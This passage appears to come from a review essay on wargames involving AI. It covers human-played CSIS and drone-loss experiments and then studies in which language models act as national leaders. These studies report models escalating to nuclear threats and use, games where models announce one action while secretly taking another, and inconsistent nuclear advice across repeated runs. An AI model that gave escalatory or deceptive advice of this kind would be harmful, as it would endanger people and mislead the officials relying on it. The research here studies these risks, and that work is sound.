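CSIS's own games, held in early 2023, had 29 players with at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple State. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing, except that only one group learned the extent of Purple's AI capabilities. The designers had scripted Purple's moves, so both groups faced the same escalation.

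In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. The groups didn't differ significantly in their overall strategy or in how forceful they were, and more than 60 per cent of players in each group combined different kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and military moves. The groups may have differed in how they probed their rival. About 60 per cent of the uninformed group's choices were at the same middling level of force, compared with 36 per cent of the informed group's.

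Purple then fired missiles at Orange's bases, and in the third round it attacked Green's airfields, ports and early-warning radars. The informed players then chose limited strikes, hoping to leave Purple a way out. The uninformed players struck harder, though without nuclear weapons, because they thought a heavy attack might end the fighting. This difference was statistically significant.

The result gives some support to RAND's concern about people who don't understand the machines they face. It gives weaker support to CSIS's conclusion that AI is not inherently escalatory, because both groups faced a rival with AI and differed only in what they knew about it. CSIS suggests adding a version in which the rival has no AI. The one significant difference came from a small group of players and several comparisons, so it could be due to chance.

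The games did not test machine speed, because people chose Green's moves and a script supplied Purple's. Still, some players in the informed group wanted to attack the systems that helped Purple make decisions, to slow the crisis and give people time to respond. Others worried that Purple's automated warning systems would mistake extra reconnaissance flights for preparations to attack.

### Do players retaliate less for a lost drone?

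*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) examines whether a state responds differently to losing an aircraft when it has a crew, a question close to the one raised by the first deaths in Wong's game. Lin-Greenberg introduces the question with two incidents. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

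Lin-Greenberg asked national security professionals to plan a response after an American military aircraft was shot down. He repeated the game with different participants, randomly varying whether the aircraft had a crew and keeping the rest of the scenario the same. He expected the loss of a drone to create less anger and less need to weaken the enemy or protect America's reputation. The games supported this, as did survey experiments with military officers. In a talk described in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, he said that none of the teams that lost a drone proposed retaliatory strikes, while every team that lost a manned aircraft chose to retaliate.

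This is the best test so far of RAND's finding that manned systems may deter better than unmanned ones, although it tests the defender's response rather than the attacker's choice. In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), a book on the same subject, Lin-Greenberg argues that drones make conflicts more frequent but less likely to escalate.

The restraint of Lin-Greenberg's players doesn't necessarily contradict Wong's game, where the allies killed a crew only after repeated losses. Lin-Greenberg's scenario was built around one lost aircraft, so it can't show when players would stop holding back. His drones also had human pilots on the ground, so his results are about crews and provide little evidence about machines that make their own decisions.

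### Can rules for unmanned vehicles help?

The think tank CNAS and Stanford's Hoover Institution ran a game with a setting closer to Wong's. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, it was set in the South China Sea six years in the future. The United States sent an aircraft carrier group to support the Philippines against China, and both powers had large numbers of unmanned submarines, ships and aircraft, some remotely controlled and others run by AI.

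Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at CNAS, wanted to know whether agreed safety rules would help. Existing rules are poorly suited to uncrewed vehicles. Some require a ship to keep lookouts on duty, which is impossible with nobody aboard, and others cover only vessels and aircraft with crews. Shugart prepared options ranging from the United States declaring its own standards to extensive negotiations with China.

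The players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China refused or broke its promise. Shugart reasoned that the Americans would probably program their vehicles to follow them anyway, and that predictable behaviour on one side still reduces accidents. Such rules are therefore a possible remedy for the problem of inadvertent escalation in RAND's study. The players' conclusion is expert judgement, and it is more convincing for collisions than for a case like the submarine campaign, where China meant to attack.

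### Representing AI and letting it play

In these games, people or a script stood in for any machine that made decisions. In her 2020 posts, Wong distinguished between representing AI in a wargame and using AI to play it, where a real program makes moves for one side. RAND's game only represented AI.

Wong argued for real AI opponents because people can imitate AI only to a limited extent. A retired officer asked to play a Chinese command program will tend to choose moves that make sense to a retired officer. A game meant to show how people cope with a machine's strange decisions therefore needs a source for those decisions other than the officer's imagination.

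Wong returned to the subject in *Artificial intelligence and wargaming* (2025), an editorial for the *Journal of Defense Modeling and Simulation* written with James Ryseff and Nick Riggs. Other articles in the same issue illustrate her distinction. Tarraf and colleagues represented AI by changing the rules and combat statistics of a commercial tabletop game to include autonomous vehicles. Davis and Bracken (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for wargaming and modeling*, discussed AI as a working part of the game. They wanted the AI to help players understand how an adversary might see a situation, and to take account of the risk of catastrophic escalation.

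Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* reports that at a 2025 conference Aaron Frank, one of Wong's co-authors on the RAND study, quoted her as fearing that "computers will do all the learning and humans will do none of it". This fear is compatible with wanting AI opponents, because an officer who loses to a program has to work out why, but may learn very little from reading a summary of a thousand games the program played against itself.

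Three wargamers at the US Naval War College raise a similar concern in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025), which is mainly about software that decides the results of moves. If a human referee rules that a missile attack has sunk a carrier, players can ask why and argue. They are more likely to accept the same ruling from a computer model with detailed charts, even though the model's assumptions about future weapons may be guesswork. Players may also look for ways to beat the program, then put tricks that work only against it into a real war plan.

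Compton and his co-authors would still use technology for some jobs. Simulations run before a game can give referees a range of likely results for, say, a submarine crossing a minefield. Models can also calculate which sensors would detect which ships, since that is largely physics, and AI can sort through the players' notes afterwards. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes a more ambitious NATO experiment that November, in which AI took part in every aspect of a wargame to test whether teams of people and AI were practical.

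### Language models as national leaders

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have made AI players much easier to create. They can read a description of a crisis and write a reply, so a researcher can have one play a president without building a special program.

Language models are very different from most of the machines in RAND's game. A warship's missile defence, for example, reacts to radar signals in seconds but can't decide to blockade a port. A language model can recommend a blockade, but the researcher has to tell it what is happening, and a person could read its advice before acting on it. The closest match in RAND's game is Laoshi, the system that advised Chinese commanders. Games between language models can therefore show what such an adviser might recommend, but not whether weapons acting at machine speed would move too fast for their owners to control, because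 the players take turns however quickly each one could answer.

The early results were worrying. As *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models make decisions for imaginary countries, with actions ranging from trade deals to nuclear attacks. All five showed some initial escalation, which was sometimes sudden and hard to predict. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

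Newer models were no gentler in the games Payne (2026) ran for *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intended action and privately chose an actual one, which could be different, from a list ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model ever gave in or withdrew, although they sometimes reduced the violence. Threats led to further escalation more often than to compliance.

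Deadlines made a large difference in Payne's games. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won 75 per cent of those with one, while Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one. One model that had seemed passive became willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when it faced defeat at a deadline.

### Where does the escalation come from?

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected to see the same thing but didn't. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own aims and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations.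 In the third, Red had an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the result was nuclear war.

Players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of Payne's games. League and Dawson suggest that a game's design may produce such results, especially when it gives the players a goal. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had offered another explanation, that models learn from texts with a lot about coercion and nuclear strategy but relatively few examples of de-escalation. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves while Payne's chose from a list, so they can't say which difference between their games and Payne's mattered.

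Other evidence suggests that wording and circumstances do matter. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a set of simulations about a dispute over Greenland, normative framing strongly reduced escalation. Payne's findings on deadlines also support this. But giving the model a goal is realistic. A government that used a language model as an adviser would presumably tell it what the government wanted, and League and Dawson's third version suggests that this is when the advice could become dangerous.

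The largest study indicates that the choice of model matters too. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models about 151 situations, 76 of them crises in which a country had to decide how far to escalate. (Jensen and co-author Yasir Atalan had also worked on CSIS's 2023 games.) The researchers varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, then gave each prompt to every model five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

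In the crises, two Chinese models, ERNIE and GLM, chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 per cent and 23 per cent of their answers respectively. All the models had the same situations and five options, so the design of the questions can't explain that gap. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Each model chose actual nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never chose it.

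The country a model advised made an even larger difference. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for only three models, by 8 percentage points at most. Some differences between countries may be reasonable, since Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

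Language may also affect what models recommend. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave models a fixed history of nine increasingly hostile rounds and asked them to decide the tenth, varying only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

The models were also inconsistent. The table shows the share of crisis prompts on which each model gave the same answer five times, and the share on which it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

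| Model | Same answer all five times | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

A commander who asked DeepSeek for advice twice could easily be told to make a nuclear threat the first time and to do something milder the second. Consistency doesn't make a model safe, however, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers and also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent.

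These were single multiple-choice questions, so they left out the bargaining that makes a wargame interesting. When the researchers repeated some of the questions with "None of the above" as an option, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about crises. They often proposed combining options or attaching conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A fixed list of options may therefore make a model look blunter than it would if it could write its own moves. The researchers also had no answers from human experts, so they could not tell whether people would have threatened nuclear war less often.

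Language models remove one of the difficulties Wong described in 2020. A researcher can start each run with a model that has no memory of earlier runs, so what a player learned in one game can't be mistaken for the effect of a new weapon in the next. Hundreds of runs can take hours, while the same number of human games would take months. But League and Dawson point out that every copy of a model has the same biases, and they compare repeated runs to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. In their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else had happened.

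To find out what causes the escalation, they propose a few hundred runs with one version of one model in a single scenario. The runs would vary whether players are given a stated goal or set their own, and whether they choose moves from a menu or write their own. They consider this the cheapest of the experiments the field needs, and would follow it with tests on other models.
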